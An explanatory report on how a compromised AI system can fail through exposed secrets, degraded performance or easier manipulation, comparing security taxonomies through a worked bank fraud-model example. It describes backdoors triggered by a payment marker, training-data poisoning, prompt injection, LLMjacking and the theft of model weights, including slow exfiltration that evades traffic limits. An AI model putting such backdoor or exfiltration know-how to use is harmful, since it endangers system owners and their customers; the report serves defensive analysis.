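# Confidentiality, model effectiveness and adversarial manipulation: three ways a compromised AI system can fail

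## What is a compromised AI system, and what three harms can follow?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a model together with the data, software, hardware and connected services that it depends on. Banks use such systems to screen card payments, hospitals use them to read scans, and software firms build chatbots on them. Intruders can break into an AI system as they can into any other computer system. A break-in can expose confidential information, make the model worse at its job, or make it easier to manipulate, so that someone who sends it the right input gets the answer they want. Anyone rating the damage needs to know whether these are separate harms that deserve separate scores or the same harm described in three ways.

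### The parts of an AI system

Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), co-signed by seven agencies abroad, including the US National Security Agency, lists six parts of an AI system: training data, the model, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The training data are the examples from which the model learns. For a bank, these would be past payments, each labelled honest or fraudulent. The model turns an input into an output, and its weights are the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Software means the frameworks and libraries developers use to build and run the model, while infrastructure and hardware are the servers, networks and specialised processors it runs on. Third-party services range from rented data storage to a contractor who builds and manages the whole system.

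Other lists cut the same object a little differently. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, write from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and count five parts. Their list has no separate entry for outside services, but it adds the run-time environment, the layer of software that lets a model run on a particular machine. That layer deserves its place. Developers often compress a model before they install it on a smaller device, and researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a model so that the compression itself triggers bad behaviour. A third list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government: NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project to adapt federal security controls to these systems,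 gives training and test data, model weights and configuration settings as examples of components. (The odd title is recent. An executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence", so new federal documents say SI and older ones still say AI.)

A model goes through two main stages: training, when an algorithm adjusts its weights until it does well on the training data, and deployment, when it handles new cases. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, sorts attacks by stage because the stage limits what an attacker can control. During training, the attacker might control some of the data, labels, weights or code. Once the model is deployed, an outsider can usually only choose its inputs. Smith and Ingram divide the life cycle into more stages, from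 collecting and labelling data through preprocessing and development to daily operation, and each gives attackers another way in.

An attacker can compromise an AI system without understanding or even looking at its model. In late 2022, as Smith and Ingram recount, someone uploaded a malicious package to a public software library under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models. Some developers' machines installed the malicious package instead of the real component, and it sent out usernames, network addresses and files from the users' home folders. Papernot (2018) writes in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that a model can only be as secure as the system that hosts it. He adds that the system's security can also depend on the model. If a network relies on a model to detect intrusions, someone who corrupts that model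 may compromise the whole network.

### Break-ins and ordinary queries

An AI system is compromised, or breached, when an unauthorised party gains access to or control over some part of it. This is close to official usage, which varies. NIST's glossary of security terms lists nine definitions of *compromise* from different publications, several of them written with secret keys in mind. Most describe the unauthorised disclosure, modification or use of something sensitive, but they differ on how certain it must be that this has happened. One requires a judgment, on the preponderance of the evidence, that a disclosure or violation has occurred, while another includes cases where an unauthorised disclosure or change "may have occurred". The looser wording has an advantage for AI systems, because a tampered model can look normal for a long time.

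Many attacks on AI systems do not involve compromising the system. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard, lists eleven kinds of deliberate attack and records whether each violates the traditional technological notion of access or authorisation. Seven of them do not. In these, the attacker sends the model carefully chosen queries through the same channel as everybody else.

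Such an attacker can still do harm. In one experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues describe, researchers reconstructed a credit-risk model on BigML, a commercial machine-learning service, with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes. They exposed workings that were supposed to be secret without breaking in. A fraudster who varies a payment slightly until one version goes through doesn't need to break in either. Vassilev and colleagues call these black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and uses its normal interfaces. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's design and training data.

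Poisoning, the corruption of training data so that the resulting model behaves wrongly, looks out of place among the seven entries. Siva Kumar and colleagues also answer "no" for it, because an attacker can often poison a model with no special privileges. For example, any Twitter user could feed bad material to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned partly from its conversations on the platform. But an intruder who breaks into a bank's training database and flips the labels has also poisoned the model, and that is clearly a breach. The same goes for backdoors, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. Siva Kumar and colleagues count backdoors as a violation of access because they picture a dishonest supplier planting them. Vassilev and colleagues also describe backdoors that enter through poisoned training data, and whether those violate access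 depends on how the attacker reached the data. The way the attacker got access, rather than the kind of damage, therefore separates a breach from a query-only attack.

Smith and Ingram argue that a conventional cyberattack on the AI part of a system is often more practical than the mathematical attacks that fill the academic literature. Their claim comes with the condition "assuming cyber access", which matters because getting in may be the hard part. Once inside, an intruder can edit the model's weights, slow the system until it is useless, or overwhelm its operators with false alarms, all without having to calculate a subtle input that fools the model. Research on AI security has tended to leave such attacks to others. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, say that attacks on the platforms that host AI systems belong in the older catalogues of cybersecurity.

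### Three objectives and three harms

Those older catalogues are based on three security objectives. The standard US statement of them is FIPS 199, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), which takes its definitions from a 2002 statute.

Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure", including protection of personal privacy and proprietary information. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and availability means timely and reliable access to information and the ability to use it. The corresponding losses are unauthorised disclosure, unauthorised modification or destruction, and disruption of access or use. These definitions apply to an AI system's weights because weights are information. An intruder who copies the weights causes a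 loss of confidentiality, and one who alters them causes a loss of integrity.

The three harms at issue here overlap with these objectives without matching them one for one.

The first harm is a loss of confidentiality as defined in the federal standard, which means that someone without authorization learns the system's data, weights or other secrets.

A model loses effectiveness when it does its intended task less well or less dependably on ordinary inputs, meaning inputs that aren't designed to trick it. The federal standard doesn't list effectiveness as an objective, but uses the word to describe how much damage a breach does. The impact is low, for instance, if an organisation can still perform its main functions but their effectiveness is "noticeably reduced". A model may become less effective because someone changed its weights, which is a failure of integrity, or because someone slowed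 it down, which is closer to a failure of availability.

The third harm involves adversarial manipulation, in which an attacker uses crafted inputs to steer a model to a chosen output. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known case in which faint noise added to a photograph of a school bus led a model to label it an ostrich. Nobody had tampered with that model. Because crafted inputs work to some degree even against intact models, the harm from a breach is increased susceptibility, meaning that an attacker with given access and knowledge succeeds more often. In another of their examples, researchers trained a road-sign model on poisoned images, which caused it to read a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign, an effect the square did not have before the poisoning.

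The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly separates effectiveness from manipulation when it describes tampering with models. Some poisoning degrades a model's performance, while backdoor poisoning leaves the model performing normally until an input contains the trigger. Standards bodies and researchers disagree about which of the classic security objectives each harm belongs under, but the difference between ordinary and crafted inputs doesn't depend on that classification.

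### Three breaches of one bank

Suppose a bank's model screens 1,000,000 card payments a day, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. The model catches 1,800 of these, or 90%, and misses the other 200. Now suppose three separate breaches, each starting from this uncompromised state.

In breach A, an intruder copies the model's weights and the bank's customer records without changing anything. The model still catches 90% of fraud the next day, but the customers' data are no longer confidential, and the copied weights may help the intruder design attacks later.

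In breach B, the intruder reads nothing of value but corrupts the weights. The model now catches 60% of fraud, or 1,200 of 2,000 fraudulent payments, so 600 more get through every day than before.

In breach C, the intruder plants a backdoor triggered by a marker, a harmless-looking detail that the intruder can add to a payment. The model still catches 90% of ordinary fraud, but a fraudulent payment with the marker passes 99% of the time.

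| | Secrets exposed | Ordinary fraud caught | Ordinary fraud that passes | Marked fraud that passes | Effect of the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any breach | No | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Breach A | Yes | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Breach B | No | 60% | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Breach C | No | 90% | 10% | 99% | 89 points |

The bank probably tracks the share of fraud it catches, which only breach B changes. On ordinary payments, that share is 90% before any breach and stays there after the theft of every customer record or with a backdoor in place. Overall accuracy would be even less useful, because honest payments far outnumber fraudulent ones. If the model raised no false alarms, it would classify 99.98% of payments correctly before breach B and 99.92% after it, a change few people would notice on a chart.

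If the bank somehow learned of the marker, it would have to compare the share of fraud that passes with the marker and without it to isolate manipulation. The difference is 89 percentage points in breach C, where 99% of marked fraud passes and 10% of unmarked fraud does, and zero in breaches A and B. Tracking marked fraud alone would not be enough, because the share that passes also rises in breach B, from 10% to 40%, as the damaged model lets more of everything through.

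Nor does it help to lump all fraud together. Once the attacker in breach C starts to use the backdoor, marked payments drag down the overall catch rate. If *m* is the share of fraudulent payments that carry the marker, the model catches 90% of the unmarked ones and 1% of the marked ones, so the overall rate is

0.90 × (1 − *m*) + 0.01 × *m* = 0.90 − 0.89*m*.

When *m* is about 0.337, or about 674 of the day's 2,000 payments, the result is 60%, the same as for breach B. A manager who saw only the daily total could not tell whether the model had become worse at spotting fraud in general or only in one gang's payments.

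Measuring the model's answers cannot reveal breach A, because the model behaves identically before and after the theft. The evidence appears instead in access logs or in stolen records that turn up for sale.

The example treats the breaches separately to keep the arithmetic simple, but a single intrusion may cause any combination of the three harms, or none if the intruder leaves before doing anything. Someone who can overwrite the bank's weights can very often read them too, and may also copy the customer records. If that person then plants the backdoor clumsily, so that detection of ordinary fraud falls from 90% to 80%, the bank has suffered all three harms.

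## How do standards and researchers classify the three harms?

Most classifications of attacks on AI start from confidentiality, integrity and availability. They classify exposed secrets in largely the same way but differ on lost performance. One assessor could record breach B, the corrupted fraud model, as an integrity failure and a colleague could record it as an availability failure, and each could cite a respectable document. Crafted inputs usually go under integrity, although some definitions of integrity don't cover them.

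### Where each harm goes

Exposed secrets are the easiest of the three harms to classify. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early survey of attacks on machine learning, adds privacy to the three classic security objectives of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and groups the four into pairs. It pairs confidentiality with privacy because attacks on either are attempts to extract information about the model or its training data. Confidentiality is at stake when the model itself is valuable property, and privacy when the training data describe patients or customers. It pairs integrity with availability because attacks on either change the model's output, often by the same methods.

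Later authors mostly kept the pairing of confidentiality with privacy but changed the name. Vassilev and colleagues call it privacy compromise, though they note that "confidentiality" is more common in traditional cybersecurity. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for auditors from a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany, moves disclosure out of security and into a separate dimension called data protection, but leaves encryption under security to avoid listing it twice. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan), makes the finest divisions, with six kinds of leakage based on whether the model, its training data, details of the application, users' inputs, reference documents or outputs get out.

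Crafted inputs are harder to classify. Siva Kumar and colleagues put them under integrity, which they define as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify a machine-learning system. But a crafted input doesn't modify the system, so their definition doesn't cover it.

Papernot and colleagues avoid the problem by defining attacks on integrity by their result, an output or behaviour the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues likewise define an integrity violation as making a model misperform against its intended objectives and produce the predictions the attacker wants. These definitions cover both fooling an intact model and triggering a backdoor, so an assessor can no longer tell from the word "integrity" whether anyone tampered with the system.

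Poretschkin and colleagues agree that a deliberately crafted input breaches integrity, but they classify the weakness it exploits under reliability rather than security, because the cause lies in the model. An auditor would therefore look for better training under reliability and for conventional protections around the model under security.

A crafted input can also do more than produce a wrong label. Papernot and colleagues imagine an attacker who shows a self-driving car something that makes it stop at once, blocking the motorway behind it. The attacker uses manipulation to cause a denial of service. Such overlaps are more common with chatbots. Vassilev and colleagues' index of attacks on generative models lists prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input, under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, a category they added for attackers who get around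 a developer's restrictions on harmful uses.

Standards and researchers disagree most about how to classify lost performance. Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning that degrades a model generally as an availability attack, and poisoning with a particular target or trigger as an integrity attack. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify both kinds as integrity attacks, even though they compare the effect of general poisoning to a denial of service. AISI Japan also puts lost performance under integrity, with the heading "model malfunction", which it applies to crafted inputs as well. An assessor who wrote only "model malfunction" in a report on the bank could mean breach B, where the model misses much more ordinary fraud, or breach C, where it misses marked fraud.

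| Scheme | Exposed secrets | Worse performance on ordinary inputs | Easier manipulation by crafted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 199 | Confidentiality | Integrity if someone altered the weights; availability if someone disrupted the service | Integrity if someone altered the weights; otherwise no clear place |
| Papernot and colleagues | Confidentiality and privacy | Availability in the definitions; integrity in the discussion of poisoning | Integrity |
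| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Confidentiality | Integrity | Integrity; for backdoors, confidentiality as well |
| Poretschkin and colleagues | Data protection | Reliability; if an attack is the cause, integrity and availability combined | Integrity for the attack; reliability for the weakness |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Privacy compromise | Availability breakdown | Integrity violation |
| AISI Japan | Confidentiality | Integrity for wrong answers; availability for missing ones | Mostly integrity |

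### Integrity or availability?

The schemes can put the same experiment in different categories. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues poisoned models that predict the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin from a patient's details. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that a poisoning rate of 8% changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. They count this as a loss of integrity, as does AISI Japan. Vassilev and colleagues, however, list the poisoning of linear regression, the type of model in the experiment, among attacks on availability. Oprea is an author of both their work and the 2018 paper, so the difference can't come from a misunderstanding of the experiment.

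Under the FIPS 199 definition, the intruder in breach B caused a loss of integrity by altering the weights without permission, regardless of the effect on the catch rate. This would be true even if the change had accidentally improved the catch rate from 90% to 92%.

For availability, Vassilev and colleagues borrow the federal standard's phrase "timely and reliable access" but apply it to the system's services instead of to information. This change makes their classification possible. After breach B, the bank can still open the file of weights and the model still answers within milliseconds, so access to the information is unaffected. But the bank no longer has a dependable fraud-screening service.

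Poretschkin and colleagues go furthest in this direction by describing a form of unavailability specific to AI, in which a system that keeps learning loses its "original form and quality" while it runs. Their example is a chatbot that users flood with expletives until it mostly produces inappropriate replies. It still answers promptly and shows no sign of an error, but they regard its availability as impaired because it no longer provides the function its operator intended. Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted, failed in much the same way, but Siva Kumar and colleagues classify that case under integrity.

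The integrity reading describes what an intruder did to the system. Investigators can check for tampering by comparing the weights with an approved copy, without running the model, and can undo it by restoring that copy. But this reading is a poor guide to the size of the damage, because changing one unimportant weight and ruining the whole model both count as unauthorised modifications.

The availability reading describes what the system's users lost. It treats a useless fraud model like one that has gone offline, which is sensible from the bank's point of view because fraudulent payments go through in both cases. It also better fits a system like Tay, whose users had permission to talk to it and damaged it by doing so. Its weakness is that engineers normally take availability to mean that a service is running. A monitor that checks only whether the fraud model responds would report perfect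 availability throughout breach B, and adding servers, a common way to keep a service available, would not correct the model's answers.

Papernot and colleagues show how hard it is to separate attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. They count attempts to reduce the quality of a model's output as attacks on availability, but later, under the heading "Targeting Integrity", they describe experiments in which researchers made classifiers less accurate by flipping training labels or inserting malicious examples. They also argue that availability is ill defined for a model in isolation and makes sense only for the whole system that uses it. This is a good reason to doubt that examining the model more closely can settle how to label breach B.

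Another difficulty with the classification of Vassilev and colleagues is that it depends on the attacker's objective. Suppose the intruder in breach B belongs to a gang that wants all of its fraudulent payments to pass, and the easiest way to do this is to corrupt the whole model. The model then misperforms but also gives the gang the answers it wants, which fits the definition of an integrity violation. The same change made by a vandal would be an availability breakdown, and the bank may never learn which kind of intruder it had.

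In *Securing AI Systems*, an extended version of the first Japanese guide, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) object to sorting attacks by objective because it creates duplicates. Model poisoning, for instance, has three identification numbers in the NIST catalogue, one each for availability, integrity and supply-chain attacks. They instead list attack methods and impacts separately and link the two. A single method can then be linked to several impacts, and an assessor can name what happened without knowing what the attacker wanted.

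This arrangement is better suited to assessing a breach, although the choice of impacts still matters. The first Japanese guide, from March 2025, listed eleven impacts. The second edition, from April 2026, lists fifteen, and three of the four additions concern availability. Two of those three are a model that refuses legitimate requests and a model that abandons its task. Together with the heading for malfunctions, they suggest a workable boundary, with missing answers under availability and wrong answers under integrity. The third, a failure to delete particular training examples from a model, fits that boundary badly. Breaches B and C also still fall on the same side of the boundary.

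Poretschkin and colleagues merged integrity and availability into a single risk area because machine-learning systems depend so heavily on data that, in their view, the AI-specific risks to the two objectives overlap more than they do elsewhere. This ends the argument over labels, but it also removes a distinction the bank needs, because a model that is bad at its job and a model with a planted weakness would fall into the same risk area. The dispute over integrity and availability is therefore mostly about words, and the bank still needs to measure ordinary and marked fraud separately, whichever classification it uses.

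### Losses and raised chances of loss

The schemes list all three harms side by side, though the harms may differ in kind. After breach A, strangers have the customer records. After breach B, the bank misses 600 more fraudulent payments on the first day and on every ordinary day after that. After breach C, the bank loses money only if somebody uses the backdoor.

Given the marker's 89-point effect, about 89 extra frauds would get through on a day with 100 marked payments. The bank can't tell from the model's weights how many marked payments to expect, because that depends on who knows about the marker, how many cards they control and how much they try to steal.

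The theory behind machine learning makes the contrast more exact. As Papernot and colleagues explain, the standard theory assumes that inputs come from a fixed but unknown probability distribution, *D*. The risk of a model *h* is its average error on inputs from that distribution,

*r*(*h*) = E[ℓ(*h*(*x*), *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *D*,

where *x* is an input, *y* is the correct answer and ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer is. Accuracy on a test set estimates this kind of average. An input that seldom occurs in *D* hardly affects it, and an input that never occurs doesn't affect it at all. In the extreme case, Papernot and colleagues point out, a model could score 100% and still misclassify a great many inputs that have zero probability under *D*.

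An attacker can send exactly those inputs. If honest customers and ordinary fraudsters never send payments with the marker in breach C, marked payments have zero probability in the bank's test data, and the backdoor does not change the model's measured accuracy. To measure susceptibility, one has to replace *D* with *A*, the distribution of inputs that a particular attacker would send, and ask how often the model gives the answer that attacker wants. That rate is 99% for the gang that planted the backdoor, but still 10% for a fraudster who has never heard of the marker. The bank has one *D*, at least for a given period, but *A* differs for every attacker, so a single number for susceptibility is meaningless without a description of who is attacking.

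The other harms also lie partly in the future. A worse fraud-detection model does no damage until someone tries to commit fraud. Stolen customer records hurt customers mainly when a thief uses them, and stolen weights can help an attacker later. Kiribuchi and colleagues account for this in their diagram of attacks and impacts, where dashed arrows mark impacts that can help with another attack. For example, they describe extracting a model as a stepping stone to crafting inputs that evade it.

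The objection is correct, but it doesn't make the harms equivalent. The federal definition treats unauthorised disclosure as a loss even if the thief never uses the secret. The bank owes its customers confidentiality, and it has failed them as soon as the secret is disclosed. As for lost performance, the bank can forecast tomorrow's ordinary fraud from last month's because thousands of unconnected people commit it. It has no comparable record for a gang that is still deciding whether to use its marker.

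In breach C, the intruder altered the weights, so under FIPS 199 the bank has lost integrity even if nobody ever uses the backdoor. That loss is distinct from increased susceptibility. The bank could also become more susceptible without any change to its system, for instance if a thief copied its weights in breach A and studied them at home. Assessors who treat "integrity" as another name for susceptibility will overlook that case.

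### Security flaws and robustness flaws

The line between ordinary and crafted inputs is less firm than the bank example suggests. Nobody puts a gang's secret marker on a payment by accident, but other weaknesses come to light in innocent use. The issue came up early in NIST's work. NIST (2019) published a first draft of its terminology for attacks on machine learning, IR 8269, which the first draft of the current catalogue replaced in 2023. *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, the response from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, opens by saying that the topic spans several specialities and needs good data science and software engineering as well as good cybersecurity.

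A camera system that detects people might miss anyone in a winter hat. In a self-driving car, this is a robustness flaw, because pedestrians wear hats in cold weather and the car still has to detect them. In a burglar alarm, the same flaw is a security problem, because a burglar who hears about it can wear a hat to avoid detection. The classification depends on whether the person in the hat is trying to fool the camera.

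The same failures can therefore be measured as a loss of effectiveness in one use and as susceptibility to manipulation in another. A developer testing the car in January would include hats among the ordinary inputs, which would lower the detector's accuracy. A developer testing the alarm might leave hats out of the ordinary test and test them separately as attacks. Neither developer is making a mistake, but their accuracy figures aren't comparable.

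Siva Kumar and colleagues separate deliberate attacks from unintended failures. They list eleven attacks and tag each with confidentiality, integrity or availability. They also list six unintended failures, including a system's inability to cope with fog, changes of brightness or noise in an image, and tag them all "safety of the system". The classification of a drop in accuracy therefore depends on whether somebody meant it to happen. That makes sense for lawyers, who care about intent, but less sense for an engineer trying to find out why a model has become worse.

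European law makes a similar distinction in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Robustness here means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which a provider might achieve with backups or a fail-safe plan. Cybersecurity means resilience to unauthorised outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. The threats to address include poisoned data, poisoned models, crafted inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

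The Act's three headings, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, don't match the three harms. Exposed secrets and adversarial manipulation both come under cybersecurity. Lost performance could come under accuracy if the model was inaccurate from the start, robustness if it failed because of a dirty lens, or cybersecurity if its dataset was poisoned. A single flaw, such as a detector's failure with winter hats, can also move between headings. It is a question of robustness when a pedestrian wears the hat, cybersecurity when a burglar does, and accuracy when the detector misses hats in ordinary winter tests.

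The sources also use the word "robustness" differently. In the Act, it mainly concerns accidents. Vassilev and colleagues use it for the ability to withstand attacks on security and privacy, and Poretschkin and colleagues use it for a risk area that includes crafted inputs. A supplier who advertises a "robust" model could truthfully mean that it copes with conditions such as fog, that it resists attackers, or both.

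Providers don't have to comply with Article 15 yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Article 15 probably wouldn't apply to the bank's fraud model anyway, because the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud.

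### Thefts that the taxonomies leave out

All of these schemes have a category for exposed secrets (Breach A), but several leave out the most obvious way that secrets can be exposed.

AISI Japan's guide covers attacks that interfere with a model's training or operation, or that exploit or tamper with its inputs and outputs. It excludes, for example, the theft of a model through a vulnerable network device. AISI Japan acknowledges that this attack targets an AI model, but the thief doesn't interfere with training or operation, or manipulate inputs or outputs. Kiribuchi and colleagues had set the same limit in 2025, assuming that ordinary protections against unauthorised network access were already in place.

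The resulting boundary is odd. The guide covers attackers who work out a model's parameters by querying it many times, and those who have physical access to a device and recover weights from its graphics processor. It does not cover attackers who get in through a badly configured router and copy the weights file, although they may obtain a perfect copy of the model.

Vassilev and colleagues set a similar limit by leaving attacks on host platforms to traditional cybersecurity, but theirs is less complete. They define a privacy compromise as the unintended leakage of restricted or proprietary information, which is broad enough to include a stolen file of weights. But the attacks they list under it for predictive models all work by inferring secrets from access to a deployed model, usually through queries, and none consists of copying the file.

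Vassilev and colleagues' scheme includes intruders as people who might control the training data, the model or the source code. It therefore has entries for breaches B and C, in which the intruder uses that control to change how the model behaves. Vassilev and colleagues also note that an attacker who can only read the data, model or code may be able to mount stronger attacks later. For breach A, their scheme covers the advantage that stolen weights give a future attacker, but has no entry for the theft itself.

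Papernot and colleagues defend such limits most clearly. They argue that while a model is in training, the confidentiality of its data and weights depends on how much access an attacker has to the host system. Using machine learning doesn't change this, so the problem is a traditional one of access control. Poretschkin and colleagues reason similarly when they leave the conventional software around a model to existing standards.

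This division of labour among researchers is reasonable, because experts in machine learning have little to add about router security. It becomes a problem when an organisation uses one of these taxonomies as a checklist for everything that can go wrong in a breach. The bank would find several entries for attackers who deduce a few customers' details from the model's answers, but none for the intruder who stole the whole database. To classify that theft, it would have to return to FIPS 199, which applies however the intruder got in.

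## What secrets can a breach expose, and how?

The intruder in breach A took the two most obvious secrets in the bank's AI system, the model's weights and the customer records. Most AI systems hold other secrets too, and losing them can harm others more than the organisation that was breached.

| Secret | Example at the bank | Main victims |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The file of learned numbers behind the fraud model | The bank, which paid for the training; the public, if the model has dangerous abilities |
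| Training records | Past payments labelled honest or fraudulent | The customers who made them |
| Users' inputs and the model's outputs | Customers' questions to the bank's chatbot, and its replies | Those customers, and anyone they wrote about |
| System instructions | Text that the bank puts ahead of every chat to tell the chatbot how to behave | The bank |
| Credentials | Passwords and access keys for connected services | Whoever owns the account and pays its bills |
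| Design knowledge | Unpublished methods for building a better fraud model | The bank, or the supplier that developed them |

A single breach can expose several of these at once. Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. In one, intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), Fireworks found that a limited set of accounts had lost "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" ("secrets" here means credentials). Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that in the other breach, intruders broke into a cloud provider and from there reached Fireworks' development machines, which exposed more customer data.

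Many of the victims had probably never heard of Fireworks. The intruders got personal information about drivers for Uber, a Fireworks customer. Gil, in *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup*, added up official notices from three US states and found that at least 7,870 people were affected. The breach also exposed transcripts of users' chats with the AI assistant in Notion, an app for notes and documents. Most of the transcripts didn't name the user, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* (2026), but they contained whatever people had typed, including any passwords.

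According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, Fireworks reported no evidence that live prompts or answers had leaked, and it doesn't keep them by default. The Notion transcripts came from a different job, in which Fireworks classified chats for Notion so that Notion's business customers could see how their staff used AI. Text that didn't leak while a model was processing it could therefore still be exposed in a dataset about how people use that model.

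The thieves seem to have wanted the credentials most. Fireworks linked its breaches to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to a company's language models and use it or resell it at the company's expense. Google's security researchers, whom Greig quotes, saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and some organisations' charges had reached $1 million before they cut the thieves off.

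Hosting companies are attractive targets because they hold many customers' secrets in one place. Researchers at the security firm Wiz tested three of them, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, by uploading malicious models and breaking through the software partitions between customers. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) reports that they reached confidential models, datasets and code on all three. The companies fixed the flaws, but a bank that guards its own network well can still have its model exposed through a hosting company's network.

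### Stealing the weights

The most detailed study of direct theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND. It focuses on the largest models, whose weights take a huge investment in computing, data and research to produce. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. To run a model, someone who has stolen its weights needs only its basic design, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

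RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. Only five of the 38 are specific to AI. The others include cracking passwords, exploiting unpatched software and badly configured servers, bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. This list gives some support to Smith and Ingram's view that conventional attacks are often the practical ones, though it doesn't show how often thieves use each method.

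The experts then judged how feasible each method was for five categories of attacker, ranked by resources. The third category includes hackers and disgruntled employees, and the fifth consists of highly resourced state operations. The experts scored each method from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker categories but higher for at least one of the two stronger ones.

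RAND bases its five security levels on these scores. Level 3, for example, is the protection a developer would need against the third category of attacker. A defence generally belongs to the lowest level at which some attacker has a realistic chance of using the method it guards against. A company worried only about criminals can therefore skip some of the measures that would stop a foreign intelligence service.

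These levels are based on expert judgment, not on measurements of how often thefts succeed. RAND describes the scores as a rough centre of opinion. The experts agreed fairly well about weaker attackers and much less about states, and most considered the feasibility of the AI-specific methods very uncertain. The levels also cover only one of the three harms. RAND left out tampering, poisoned training data and loss of service, so a bank that reached level 3 would have good protection against breach A but no assurance about breaches B and C.

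### How long does it take to copy a model?

Large models have one natural defence, their size. If a model has *n* weights, each stored in *b* bytes, and the thief's connection carries *r* bits a second, the copying time in seconds is

*t* = 8*nb* / *r*,

because a byte is 8 bits. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes (GB), or 1.12 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit a second, the thief needs 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes. At 1 megabit a second, the same theft takes about 13 days.

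Other secrets are much smaller. The sizes in the last two rows below are illustrative.

| Secret | Size | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Time at 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 13 days |
| The same weights compressed to half a byte each | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 3 days |
| A million customer records of 1 kilobyte each | 1 GB | 8 seconds | 2 hours |
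| System instructions of 10 kilobytes | 0.00001 GB | Under a thousandth of a second | Under a tenth of a second |

Limiting a chatbot server's outgoing traffic can slow the theft of the model's weights without disrupting normal use, because replies are small. A 500-word reply is about 3 kilobytes, so a connection of 1 megabit a second can carry around 40 replies a second. A bank with a modest number of users could impose that limit without anyone noticing. A thief would have to fill the whole connection for 13 days to steal the weights, and customers would probably complain long before then.

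A patient thief could use only a tenth of the connection's capacity and copy the weights over 130 days. RAND notes that most well-resourced intruders who settle into a network go undiscovered for years, so a limit on the connection needs an alarm for steady, unexplained traffic. The limit also protects only the connection it applies to. An engineer might keep a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine or carry a copy out on a drive. RAND therefore recommends interfaces that let staff use the weights without being able to read the whole file.

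Traffic limits offer almost no protection for credentials or system instructions, and little for customer records. They protect design knowledge even less. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines this knowledge, meaning the unpublished techniques that make AI systems cheaper or better. One conversation may be enough to convey such a technique, and a visitor may be able to read it off a screen.

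Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways these insights can get out. The experts they consulted considered the human routes, such as recruiting an employee as a source, highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. An employee can also accidentally reveal an insight at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the higher levels, this means restricting researchers' travel and communication, which would change how a laboratory works far more than securing a file would.

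They define five levels for insights, separate from the levels for weights, and accept that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights. A single confidentiality score can therefore hide a large difference in protection between the two.

### What a model's answers give away

An outsider can also learn secrets from a model without copying any files. Researchers mostly study three methods: recovering text the model has memorised, working out whose records were in the training data, and reconstructing the model itself.

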